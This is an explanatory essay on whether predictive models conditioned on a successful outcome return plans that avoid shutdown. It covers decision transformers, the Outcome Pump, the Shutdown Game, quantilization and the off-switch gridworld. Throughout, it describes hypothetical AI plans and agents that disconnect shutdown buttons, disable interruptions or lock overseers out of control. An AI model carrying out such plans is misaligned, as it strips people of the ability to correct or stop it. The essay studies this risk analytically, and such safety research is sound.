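# Shutdown-avoiding plans from predictive models conditioned on success

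## Predictive models, conditioning and oversight

A predictive model is an AI model that assigns probabilities to what comes next, such as the next word of a document, the next frame of a video, or the next move in a game. People can get a plan from such a model by stipulating that a project succeeded, having the model fill in the events that led to the success, and treating those events as instructions. The method interests AI safety researchers because the model pursues no goal of its own, which removes one familiar source of danger. It also worries them because some of the plans may succeed by putting an AI system beyond its supervisors' control.

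Suppose someone gives a language model the opening of a report dated December 2036. The opening says that a ten-year programme to eradicate malaria, run day to day by AI systems, has succeeded, and that the following chapters describe how. The model continues with budgets, a series of drug trials, the order in which countries joined, and perhaps a paragraph on how the programme dealt with officials who wanted to suspend it. This text is a likely continuation of a document that starts this way. Nobody gave the model the aim of eradicating malaria, and its training never rewarded it for a fall in cases.

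### The terms

The language model in this example is the *predictive model*, or *predictor*. Its developers train it to assign probabilities to observations, text or events, and do not reward it for the effects of its answers. The request is an *outcome-conditioned query* because it fixes an outcome and the model predicts the rest given that outcome. The *plan* is the sequence of actions in the continuation, which a person or a program may then carry out. The model's *base distribution* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the different ways of running a malaria programme before the query specifies success.

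*Oversight* is people's ability to see what a system is doing, correct it and shut it down. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which contains the human-oversight rule of the EU's AI Act, lists similar abilities for high-risk systems. Supervisors must be able to interpret the output, disregard, override or reverse it, and safely stop the system with a stop button or something similar. A *shutdown-avoiding plan* is one that succeeds partly by preventing overseers from stopping it.

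Real language models fit the definition of a predictor only roughly. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an essay on building AI that stays open to correction, reserves the word for models that respond to their input as a Bayesian reasoner would, with no later training that has made their probabilities less accurate. Chatbots often don't meet this definition. The essay's example is GPT-4, whose stated probabilities matched its actual accuracy less well after fine-tuning than before. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think it plausible that many fine-tuned models still behave as predictors, though they are unsure about those tuned with human feedback. They also list other accounts of what a language model might be, from a loose bundle of heuristics to a deceptive agent. The malaria query is harmless or worrying for different reasons under each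 account, and the discussion here assumes that the model is a predictor.

### Conditioning

Conditioning on an outcome means keeping the sampled worlds in which it occurs and discarding the rest. *Conditioning*, a textbook chapter on probabilistic programs, illustrates this with three fair coins, each counting 1 or 0. If only tosses totaling at least 2 are kept, four equally likely patterns remain. The first coin shows 1 in three of them, so its probability of showing 1 rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The coin itself is unchanged, but tosses in which it shows 0 are less likely to total at least 2.

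Plans behave the same way. Imagine, with invented numbers, that a predictor generates 1,000 histories of the malaria programme. In 800 the programme relies on bed nets and existing drugs, and 40 of those succeed. In the other 200 it bets on a new vaccine, and 40 of those succeed too. Keep the 80 successes and half of them are vaccine histories, although vaccines made up only a fifth of the original sample. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without any sampling:

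P(plan | success) = P(success | plan) × P(plan) / P(success)

The probability of a plan given success is the chance that the plan succeeds, times the plan's probability in the base distribution, divided by the overall chance of success. For the vaccine, that is 0.20 × 0.20 / 0.08 = 0.50.

A planner maximizing its chance of success would always choose the vaccine, which succeeds four times as often. The conditioned predictor returns it only half the time, because its output also depends on how likely each action was before conditioning. *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, an essay that tests the idea on a toy "Shutdown Game", mainly argues that even a helpful action can stay rare after conditioning if it was rare enough to begin with.

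Conditioning on a late event changes the probabilities of earlier ones, so a query about 2036 can return a plan that starts in 2027. Hubinger and colleagues give the example that if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably there yesterday. The discovery is evidence of the burial but did not cause it.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a language model's prompt as a condition, because it restricts the model to worlds in which that text exists. Nobody needs to generate a thousand histories and discard most of them. Conditioning through a prompt complicates the malaria query in two ways.

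The prompt ensures that every sampled world contains a report of success, but not that the report is true. Malaria may be gone in most of these worlds, but in others the report is fictional, mistaken or forged. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of prompt an observation conditional, and stress that users can't directly condition on the fact behind the report. Adding details such as independent news coverage or signed statements from experts helps, but these are also observations and can be misleading too.

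The other complication is the date. A model trained only on text from the past may treat a report dated 2036 as something a person wrote today and dated ahead. When Hubinger and colleagues tested future dates on models of the GPT-3.5 generation, the models tended to use "today" to mean the present. One of them often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they carried a date after 2022, though it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. This evidence is anecdotal and the models are old. The proposed fixes are straightforward. Developers could train on documents in chronological order, or label every document with its date and web address, so that a future date becomes an ordinary condition. Without such a fix, the model's answer to the malaria query may be closer to plausible fiction than to a forecast.

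### The decision transformer

The clearest working example of acting on a conditioned prediction comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act so as to collect reward. The total reward over a sequence of actions is the *return*. Standard methods estimate how much return each action will bring and push the system towards the better ones. Instead of estimating returns, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treated the problem as predicting the next item in a sequence. Earlier work on "upside-down reinforcement learning" had trained models to produce actions that match a requested return, and a similar system, the Trajectory Transformer, appeared at about the same time as Decision Transformer.

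The method needs a fixed record of past attempts, good and bad. For each moment t in an attempt, a program adds up the rewards that were still to come:

R̂(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

This sum is the *return-to-go*. The program can compute it only because the attempt is already over. It then writes out the attempt as a string of triples, each holding a return-to-go, a state and an action:

R̂(1), s(1), a(1), R̂(2), s(2), a(2), …

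Training teaches the model to predict the next action. The model receives the recent part of the string up to the current state and outputs an action, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the recorded action. The procedure does not treat high returns as better than low ones. A lost game is as useful an example as a won one, since it shows how play goes in games that end with a low score.

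A person supplies the preference for high scores, and only at test time. The person enters a high return-to-go and the starting state, and the model outputs the action it predicts for a record with that label. A program executes the action, reduces the return-to-go by the reward received, adds the new state to the string and calls the model again, until the episode ends. If the task can only succeed or fail, the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the person enters 1.

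Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a search for the shortest path through a graph. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the walk reaches the goal, so a walk that gets there in four steps has a return-to-go of −4 at its start. They trained a model only on random walks. When they weighted generation towards the highest returns, the model produced shortest paths. Some of the random walks had taken short routes by luck, and conditioning on a high return-to-go selects the behaviour in those walks.

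A harder test was a puzzle in which the agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third, with a single reward at the end. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 1,000 random episodes, the decision transformer succeeded in 71.8% of attempts and a leading value-estimating method in 13.1%. A much simpler procedure, training a model to imitate only the successful episodes, reached 69.9%. With 10,000 episodes, both the decision transformer and the simpler procedure reached about 95%. The simpler procedure is the coin-toss recipe applied to actions, and on this puzzle the decision transformer did hardly anything more. On the Atari game Breakout, where data were scarce, the decision transformer did far better than imitation of the best episodes, apparently because it also learned something about the game from the weaker ones.

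The approach is still in use. *C2* (2026) applies it to automatic bidding for online advertisements, where the state includes the remaining budget and time, the action adjusts the bids, and the return-to-go is the total reward still to come before the campaign ends. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that users generally set the initial target return above the theoretical maximum to get the best behaviour, even though a target that is too high or too low hurts performance. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes more moderate targets, such as a fixed score the user would be happy with, or a percentile of the scores already recorded.

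### Three ways of getting a plan

A return-conditioned action model takes a number, the target return, as its condition and outputs one action at a time. The decision transformer is the standard example. There is no complete plan for a person to read unless someone first runs the model in a simulator.

**A language model prompted with a success** gives its plan as text. The prompt implies the condition, which can be far more flexible than a number but is also vaguer. Developers can also train the condition into the model. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that the common practice of fine-tuning a language model on its own successful answers has the same structure as a decision transformer. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the tuned model approximates the original model conditioned on success. After such training,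 a user who never mentions success still gets a conditioned answer, so reading the prompt may not reveal the condition.

**A question-answering predictor inside a larger program** gives probabilities, and ordinary code turns them into a plan. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of this kind, called Scientist AI, in which the Predictor only answers questions and auditable code around it supplies any agency. The code can query which plan was probably in use, given that the programme succeeded, and sample a plan in proportion to the resulting probabilities. This is conditioning, and the base distribution still affects which plan is chosen. Alternatively, the code can query how likely success is under each candidate plan and choose the plan with the highest probability. This makes the surrounding program an optimiser,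 although the predictor is the same. In the malaria example, it would pick the vaccine every time, but it would just as readily pick a far stranger plan if the predicted odds were slightly better.

### Sampling a plan and carrying it out

A predicted plan has no effect until someone or something acts on it. *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* gives the example of training a model on grandmasters' chess games, having it predict a grandmaster's next move, and playing that move. Acting on the model's predictions turns the whole system into a chess player. A decision transformer's predictions are acted on automatically, many times per episode. With a language model, a person may read and approve the plan, or a program may pass the text straight to its tools.

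*Using predictors in corrigible systems* separates goal-directed behaviour in a model's output from goal-directed behaviour in the model. A predictor can write out a ruthless administrator's schemes without sharing the administrator's goals, just as a novelist can. But the essay concedes that instructions that would be catastrophic "if followed" are equally catastrophic whether they come from a predictor or from an agent with its own goals. The predictor's advantage is that, being indifferent to the outcome, it has no reason to hide the danger or press anyone to act.

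A plan can also turn out worse in practice than the sample suggested. Successful histories reflect both good choices and good luck, and, as Russo points out, a system that copies the choices cannot recreate the luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simple gambling task in which a decision transformer given a high target return chooses risky bets over the better safe option, even with unlimited data, because the high-return records are full of bets that paid off.

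Luck also matters for oversight. In one continuation of the malaria report, the supervisors could have halted the programme at any time but happened never to want to. In another, they tried to halt it in the third year but no longer could. Both continuations fit the opening sentence equally well, and a reader could use the actions in either one as a plan. Can a model with no stake in the outcome return a plan that disables oversight? If so, can the person asking word the query to prevent it?

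## How a plan can avoid shutdown when the model wants nothing

A device with no desires can return a plan that disables oversight. The best-known illustration, which involves no AI, is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The pump is not sentient. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If someone connects it to a coin, specifies heads and flips, the coin lands heads, because the pump resets every history in which it doesn't. Conditioning a predictive model on success similarly excludes the sampled histories in which success doesn't occur.

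The user can also vary how strongly to favour an outcome. If the chance of a reset is 99% after heads and 1% after tails, the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1. To get as much money as possible from a machine, the user can make a reset slightly less likely for each larger sum, without knowing the largest possible sum.

In the story, the user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, can't go in after her. The pump doesn't accept requests in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and sets the pump so that a reset is less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body far from the centre.

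The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, which is something like an off switch. Every wish carries a reset probability of nearly 1 for histories in which the user presses the button, which is meant to rule out anything the user would hate. The user reaches for the button, but a flaming beam kills them before they can press it. If the button isn't pressed, the pump's settings don't distinguish between a user who is content and one who is dead.

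Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a similar case in a 2021 conversation about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky had once written an unpublished story about a time loop whose events had to lead back to their own starting point. The people who built the time machine died in the loop, though nobody in the story plotted against them. If they had lived, they would not have let the traveller go back, and the loop would not have closed.

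In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the essay is about how much a person would have to specify to get what they value, not about what an AI can understand. If the user forbids the explosion, the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The beam that keeps the user from pressing the button illustrates a narrower problem, that a plan can avoid a penalty for being stopped by making it impossible for anyone to stop it.

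### Are only improbable wishes unsafe?

The essay concludes that no wish made to such a device is safe. One commenter replied that only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe. Firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw people out, so a pump that merely discards failures will usually produce a rescue. Someone will probably carry the mother out if the user allows twenty minutes, but something bizarre has to happen if the user demands that she be 100 metres away within five seconds.

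Another commenter objected that the pump samples from physics, not from anyone's expectations. A little extra heat in the right place, setting off a chain reaction, might be a more probable disturbance than a fire engine arriving five minutes early. A further reply pointed out that, if so, the problem is less the wish than having built a machine that samples from such an inhuman distribution.

The original reply is a strong argument when applied to a predictive model. The model's base distribution comes largely from records of human activity, and most successful projects in those records succeeded with their supervisors still in place, so a modest request should mostly return modest means. But the reply gives no reassurance about improbable requests. A predictor given an extremely unlikely headline about malaria may also return a history in which the headline was false. Similarly, the pump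 in the essay breaks down when a wish is too unlikely, and a commenter added that its sensors would start reporting successes that had not happened.

### An argument in four premises

The pump shows that a harmful route can come out of a process without desires. To conclude that a predictor is likely to return shutdown-avoiding plans, and that this matters, one needs something like the following:

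1. The goal is hard, so most plans in the base distribution fail.
2. Overseers would stop some of the routes that would otherwise reach it.
3. Routes that overseers cannot stop therefore succeed more often.
4. Someone carries out the sampled plan.

Let B stand for plans that make oversight unable to stop them. Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by P(B) gives

P(B | success) / P(B) = P(success | B) / P(success)

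The overall success rate, P(success), is an average over plans of both kinds. If B plans succeed more often than the others, the right-hand side is greater than 1, and B plans make up a larger share of the successes than of the original sample. The formula has no term for what the model wants. The difficulty of the goal limits the size of the effect. For example, if half of all plans succeed, conditioning can at most double the share of any one kind.

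**The goal is hard.** Much of what people ask of AI models is not hard in this sense. If someone asks a predictor how a rural clinic got its vaccines delivered on time, the answer will involve phone calls and a refrigerated van. But people would want a very capable predictor largely because it might find a way to do things nobody has managed to do, and they will be tempted to ask it for that. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he could build a very safe system if one that did nothing, like a rock, were enough to save the world.

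However, a goal can be hard without giving overseers anything to obstruct. Ngo suggested that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky thought this might well be easier to build than a general scientist, and said that if a machine-checkable proof could save the world, building such an AI would immediately become the obvious line of research. The argument concerns goals like eradicating malaria, which is hard partly because of governments, budgets and people who may say no, rather than goals like proving a theorem, where the difficulty is in the mathematics.

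**Overseers would stop some routes.** Real overseers make mistakes and care about things that the query left out, so they would sometimes stop a plan that would have worked. For example, a plan might end malaria by releasing engineered mosquitoes in countries that had refused them, and good overseers would stop it. The essay on wishes bears most on this premise, because the more a stated outcome leaves out, the more ways there are to reach it that people would refuse. If overseers shared the goal and judged perfectly, they would halt only the programmes that were going to fail anyway, and disabling them would not make success more likely.

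The premise most likely to fail is that **routes overseers cannot stop succeed more often**. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a route to eradication works 30% of the time when nobody interferes, and that overseers would halt it a third of the time, whether or not it was going to work. It then succeeds 20% of the time. A version that first removes their power to halt it succeeds 30% of the time, but only if removing that power does not itself lower the chance of success. If overseers discover the attempt half the time, and discovery ends the programme, that version succeeds 15% of the time. Conditioning on success would then make that version rarer.

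Overseers also provide money, permits and corrections, and a programme that shuts them out loses these. The premise that shutting them out makes success more likely therefore depends on the task and on who the overseers are. It is most plausible when the system carrying out the plan is much more capable than its overseers, so that it can evade them easily and gains little from their help. With today's institutions and an ordinary public health programme, the premise could easily be false.

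If the base distribution contains many histories in which the overseers kept full control but never wanted to use it, most of the successes can come from those histories even when the premise is true.

A sampled plan is only text until someone carries it out, and people can read it and reject it first. Ngo raised a version of this objection with Yudkowsky, asking him to suppose that the system only writes its plans down for humans to look at. Yudkowsky asked how the system selects the plans that the humans see. He said that if it designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person reads them and retypes them into an email.

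Ngo then proposed a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky accepted that this would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. If someone gave the planner the real world as its hypothetical, its plans would be as dangerous as those of a system that cared about the real world, even though nothing inside the planner had changed. Yudkowsky also warned that a plan that would kill the planner's operators in the hypothetical situation might kill them in the real one too.

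The email example works because the person retyping the sequence can't tell what it does. If a paragraph in the malaria report describes locking health ministers out of the control system, a reader can understand it and refuse to carry out the plan, which is a good safeguard. Refusal is a weaker safeguard when a plan has ten thousand technical steps, and usually nobody reads a decision transformer's output at all.

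Conditioning on success also makes reading a plan a less reliable check, in a subtler way. If programmes like this normally go through a review, then in most histories where the programme succeeded, the reviewers approved the plan. Conditioning on success therefore favours plans that reviewers would approve, whether because the plans are sound or because the reviewers missed something. The predictor is not optimised to deceive reviewers, so this effect should be weaker than deliberate concealment. Even so, a plan's harmless appearance is weaker evidence that it is safe than it would be if someone had picked the plan at random.

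### Bensinger's random plan

The four premises support only the conclusion that shutdown-avoiding plans are more common among successes than they were before conditioning. Rob Bensinger makes a much stronger claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length. All that is known about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing fast-running whole-brain emulation (software that reproduces the workings of a human brain at high speed). Bensinger claims that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

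Three reasons support the claim. Succeeding at something this hard usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Whatever the goal, a plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. And people are both resources and threats, because their bodies, food and air can be used, and they could interfere, for instance by building a rival AI with a different plan. Overseers who might press a stop button are an obvious example of such a threat, so the third premise above is a small part of Bensinger's argument.

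Bensinger says the danger comes from the task itself rather than from some property of an agent. He grants that some plans for achieving a difficult outcome are safe, but says the vast majority are not. He thinks people find this hard to believe because nearly all the impressive plans they have seen came from other people, who share many of their values and ways of thinking.

The argument is less secure when applied to real AI rather than imaginary plans. Bensinger argues that machine learning is on course to produce systems that are more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans, but adds in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. In this view, training on human text doesn't remove the worry, because a system can model people well without working as they do, just as a person can model clouds without being a cloud. Bensinger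 leaves open whether systems like GPT could ever become capable enough to build a brain emulation.

In the discussion under the essay, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to the word "random". He pointed out that any way of generating plans, or of training a neural network, can be described as random sampling from some distribution. That description alone doesn't show that the plans are dangerous. For the conclusion to follow, the argument needs a specific distribution and an account of how it differs from the one behind human plans. Pope also thought that training on human data gives networks at least somewhat human-like tendencies.

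Another commenter in the same discussion didn't see why lethal plans should dominate even under Bensinger's assumptions. If shorter plans get more weight, a plan that includes taking over the world may get less, since it takes longer to describe than one that just builds the emulation. A higher chance of success doesn't show that lethal plans dominate either, because Bensinger's sample contains only successful plans. Which kind dominates depends on how many successful plans of each kind there are at each length, which nobody has counted.

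Ngo objected to the essay's emphasis. He is worried about advanced AI himself, specifically about agents that try to achieve goals, and he thought it plainly wrong to call that concern a misconception. A defender of the essay replied that instrumental convergence is a property of problems rather than of agents, and that newcomers misunderstand this so often that it belongs at the start. The defender has a point about predictors. Anyone who thinks the danger requires an agent with goals will conclude that a system without goals is safe, and the Outcome Pump is a counterexample to that conclusion.

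### Convergence over goals and over plans

Alex Turner argues that the defender's use of "instrumental convergence" conflates two claims. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner defines *instrumental convergence* as the claim that most goals an AI might have give it a reason to take similar actions, such as seeking power. Turner introduces the term *success-conditioned convergence* for the claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour by the AI.

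One could test for instrumental convergence by listing a hundred goals, from curing malaria to making paperclips, and counting how many would be easier to achieve for an agent that nobody could switch off. Most existing theory takes this approach. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers agents whose basic desires are randomly selected. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli look at many ways of making decisions, from optimal to random, because real trained systems may be far from optimal.

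Testing for success-conditioned convergence means fixing one goal, collecting a hundred plans that achieve it, and counting how many prevent shutdown. This is the relevant test for a predictor asked about a successful malaria programme, because the predictor has no goals to vary. Results about randomly chosen goals therefore don't automatically apply to it.

Turner's main objection is that a count of plans means nothing until someone says how the plans are weighted. The world determines which plans are possible and how well each would work, but not which one gets chosen. Turner's example is a person in a long hallway with bananas behind a one-way door at one end and apples behind a one-way door at the other. The building prevents the person from getting both fruits but doesn't determine which door they take. Bensinger's length-weighted sample is an assumption about how plans get chosen, though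 he presents the danger as a fact about the task.

Turner uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how a system works out its next action, including goals, rules of thumb and search procedures. One reader replied that this amounts to a prior over policies and need not be about the system's internal workings. That reading is convenient for a predictor, because its base distribution is such a prior and so counts as "psychology" in Turner's sense, even though it may not be psychological in the ordinary sense.

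### When safety costs nothing, something or everything

People who say the danger is in the task, according to Turner, are tacitly assuming a system that chooses like this:

f(Plans) = argmax over p in Plans of SuccessProbability(p)

The system picks the plan with the highest chance of success and ignores everything else. Restricting it to safe plans may lower the best chance available, and the *alignment tax* is the size of that drop. If the best malaria plan of any kind has a 40% chance of success and the best safe one has 25%, the tax is 15 percentage points. The tax is a fact about the world, so predicting whether the system will choose the safe plan anyway also requires knowing something about the system.

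When the tax is zero and safe plans are easy to find, Turner attributes all of the danger to how the system selects plans. A conditioned predictor complicates this case because it samples plans instead of taking the best one. The safe plans might include one as likely to succeed as any other plan, but also thousands that would almost certainly fail, which could pull their average success rate below that of the unsafe plans. Conditioning on success would then increase the share of unsafe plans even though the tax is zero.

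At the other extreme, there is no safe way to succeed. Turner's example is the goal of torturing everyone forever, where the danger is in the task itself and no choice of system helps. An example closer to oversight would be a query stipulating that nobody could have suspended the malaria programme at any time during its ten-year run. Every history that fits this query lacks oversight, whatever the base distribution was. Turner notes that neither Bensinger nor others who make the argument claim that ambitious technology has no safe way to succeed.

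Most tasks of interest fall in between. For these, according to Turner, the world determines how much chance of success a safe plan gives up, and the system's way of choosing determines whether it sacrifices safety for success. An honest AI with an imperfect safety filter might reject a dangerous plan that is likely to succeed and keep looking for a safe one. A predictor doesn't make that decision, and how often it returns the safer plan depends on its base distribution and the query. This puts more of the responsibility on the people who train it and the person who asks.

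### Replies to Turner

The best reply in the comments on Turner's essay uses two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Someone who slides the door shut will practically never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. The natural explanation is that very few arrangements are that lopsided. This explanation holds for a person closing an ordinary door, even though a device could in principle track every particle and move the door fast enough to let them through in one direction only.

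The commenter thought the same could be true of AI. If most programs that lead to brain emulation also kill everyone, that might be a good first explanation of why a particular attempt went wrong, even though a safer way of choosing programs exists in principle. A rebuttal would have to show that the safer choice is likely in practice. The commenter acknowledged that the AI case might not resemble the gas, and that the discussion had not settled this. Turner disagreed in part. He answered that even if the claim about programs is true, it's wrong to blame the space of programs rather than the way people generate a distribution over them.

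The gas analogy is persuasive for gas because physicists know a good deal about how the particles are distributed. Little is known about how plans are distributed, and what is known does not support a length-weighted draw. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that when a language model outputs part of a skilful plan, it is almost always because a human would have output something similar in the same circumstances. If so, a malaria plan from such a model starts out much closer to what a health ministry might propose than to a random string that happens to work.

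Bensinger's "vast majority" claim therefore doesn't apply to a predictor without an argument about its distribution over plans. But a plan can still be dangerous when whatever produced it wants nothing, and control over people can still be useful for completing a hard task. Turner doesn't deny this, and says explicitly that the essay is not an argument that advanced AI will be safe. For a predictor, his objection is that the argument needs estimates of how common shutdown-avoiding plans are before conditioning on success, and how much more often they succeed than other plans. A model that assigns these plans zero probability will never produce one, however useful it would be.

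Turner thinks the other side could validly conjecture a weaker claim, that optimizing a system hard for success may, by default, make it select dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. This conjecture doesn't apply to a pure predictor, since its training never rewarded it for success, but it may apply if developers then train the predictor on its own successful plans.

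## How much conditioning on success raises the odds

A simple rule combines the two estimates that Turner's objection calls for. Let D stand for a plan that disables oversight and S for success. Then

P(D | S) / P(not D | S) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(S | D) / P(S | not D)]

The left-hand side is the odds of D after conditioning. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable success is when the plan disables oversight than when it doesn't. The rule comes from dividing Bayes' rule for D by Bayes' rule for not-D, which cancels P(S).

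The invented plan to eradicate malaria succeeds 20% of the time under ordinary oversight and 30% of the time if the programme removes the overseers' power without being caught, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If one plan in a thousand disables oversight in the base distribution, conditioning on success raises the odds of such a plan from 1:999 to 1.5:999, and its probability from 0.1% to about 0.15%. If overseers catch half of the attempts and those attempts fail, the ratio is 0.75 and the probability falls to about 0.075%.

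Neither change matters much in practice. The likelihood ratio would have to be 999 for the predictor to return such a plan half the time. The moderate interference people usually have in mind when they argue that oversight gets in the way would produce a much smaller ratio. The ratio gets that large only if success is almost impossible while oversight works.

### A ceiling on the probability

Someone who doesn't know the likelihood ratio can still put a limit on the answer. P(S | D) can't be more than 1, so Bayes' rule gives

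P(D | S) ≤ P(D) / P(S)

In the sample of 1,000 malaria histories, 8% succeeded. If 0.1% of all plans disable oversight, then at most 1.25% of the successful plans do. If the goal is so hard that only 0.1% of histories reach it, that maximum rises to 100%.

*Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* compares this limit to "natural quantilisation". The term comes from Jessica Taylor's proposal for software agents that tolerate mistakes in their stated goals, which was announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A maximiser told to make money on the stock market might crash the market if nobody had told it not to. A *quantilizer* makes a less extreme choice. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines it as an agent that ranks the actions in a set of demonstrations by how well they score on the stated goal, then picks at random from the top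 fraction q (the best tenth if q = 0.1).

A quantilizer never chooses an action more than 1/q times as often as the demonstrators did. If "success" means landing in the top tenth, conditioning on success is the same procedure, with q equal to P(S). Taylor's guarantee about harm also carries over. If the demonstrators' actions cause an average harm of k that the stated goal leaves out, a quantilizer's actions cause at most k/q on average. This assumes that nothing the goal leaves out can make things better.

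Carey tried quantilizers on three control tasks with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the real aim was to hop along without falling. On all three tasks, quantilizers did better on the real aim than learners that maximised the misleading score. They clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. So limited selection seems to protect against gaming the score, but the evidence that it also improves on the demonstrators is mixed.

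*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilizers with a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very probably fine. The same example shows how a success query can go wrong. Suppose a test discards 998 of 1,000 apples, and the rotten one is among the two left. Discarding good apples has raised the chance of picking the rotten one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. The designer of a quantilizer controls how many apples stay in the heap by choosing q. With a success query, that number depends on the success rate, and the person asking often has little idea what it is.

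### The Shutdown Game

*Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* illustrates the argument with a thought experiment called the Shutdown Game. Player 1 plays an Atari game and tries to get a high score. Player 2 is a supervisor with a shutdown button, which sets Player 1's reward to 0 and stops them from acting. Player 2 presses it in 1% of games. Player 1 can disconnect the button on any turn and still make a normal move, so disconnecting it doesn't hurt their score.

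A reward maximiser disconnects the button as soon as possible. It would do so even if Player 2 pressed the button in only one game in a million, because disconnecting it loses no reward and slightly raises the expected total. A decision transformer predicts what a player with a high score would do. If the players in its training data rarely disconnected the button, the high scorers among them rarely did either, and the model correctly predicts that the button stays connected.

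The essay doesn't give a rate for disconnecting, so this example assumes that 0.1% of the recorded players do it and that everyone reaches the target score unless the supervisor stops them. Out of a million games, 1,000 players disconnect the button and all of them succeed. The other 999,000 leave it alone, and the supervisor stops 1% of them, so 989,010 succeed. Conditioning on success therefore raises the share of disconnectors only from 0.1% to about 0.101% (1,000 of 990,010).

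If the supervisor instead presses the button in 99.9% of games, the 1,000 disconnectors still succeed, but only 999 of the other players do. Disconnectors then make up 1,000 of 1,999 successes, or about 50%, even though the recorded players are no more inclined to disconnect than before. The table shows results for other press rates, with 0.1% of players disconnecting in every row.

| Games in which the supervisor presses | Likelihood ratio | Disconnectors among the successes |
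|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.101% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 1% |
| 99% | 100 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 91% |

Making the game itself harder doesn't change the probability that a successful player is a disconnector, provided disconnectors are no better at the game than anyone else. Suppose only 2% of players can reach the target score even when nobody interferes. At a 1% press rate, the ceiling P(D)/P(S) rises from 0.101% to about 5%, but the actual probability stays at 0.101% because the difficulty removes the same proportion of both groups. Knowing only that a goal is hard therefore doesn't rule out a large effect, but the effect can be large only if oversight is a major reason attempts fail.

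An example in the discussion under the essay shows that conditioning on success preserves bad habits by the same arithmetic. Suppose 99% of players begin by slapping a button that has a 1% chance of destroying them. Half of the survivors go on to win, and so do half of the players who never slapped it. Slapping is pointless and slightly dangerous, but almost 99% of the winners did it, so a decision transformer asked for a win will almost always do it too. Similarly, a predictor that copies successful players leaves the shutdown button connected because most players do, and it would just as readily leave a useful safety device disconnected if most players did.

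### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an experiment with a similar game. An agent in a small warehouse earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The direct route goes through a narrow corridor, where there is a 50% chance that an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. A button disables the interruption, but the agent has to take a longer path to reach it.

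An agent gets the most reward on average by going to the button first. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so they also scored agents on a hidden measure that counts only the uninterrupted episodes. They trained two standard reinforcement learners on this task and several others where the visible reward leaves out something the designer wants. Both learned to collect the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden measures. One would expect this from reward maximisers, and the experiments didn't test a conditioned predictor.

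Pressing the button disables the interruption and doubles an agent's chance of reaching the goal. By the odds rule, if 0.1% of recorded agents pressed it, a predictor conditioned on reaching the goal would press it about 0.2% of the time. A predictor conditioned on the highest score would never press it, because the detour to the button loses points and the highest-scoring agents took the short route and happened not to be interrupted.

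Players may also rarely disconnect the off switch because they don't yet understand what it does. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the warehouse to text and ran four language models through it without telling them the goal or the rules. One of them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored very well on the hidden measure. But when they read its reasoning, they found that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, was shut down, and concluded that it must have picked the item up. A record full of players like this would suggest that disconnecting is very rare, but that estimate would be useless for predicting players who know what an off switch does.

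### Rare threats and bottlenecks

A commenter on the Shutdown Game thought that decision transformers would rarely deal with rare threats, but could learn to get past rare bottlenecks with high probability. The first and fifth rows of the table show the difference. A supervisor who presses the button in 1% of games is a rare threat. Almost all players who ignore this threat succeed, so success is only very weak evidence that a player disconnected the button. With a 99.9% press rate, getting past the supervisor is a bottleneck, meaning a step without which success is very unlikely. Success is then strong evidence that the player took steps to prevent shutdown.

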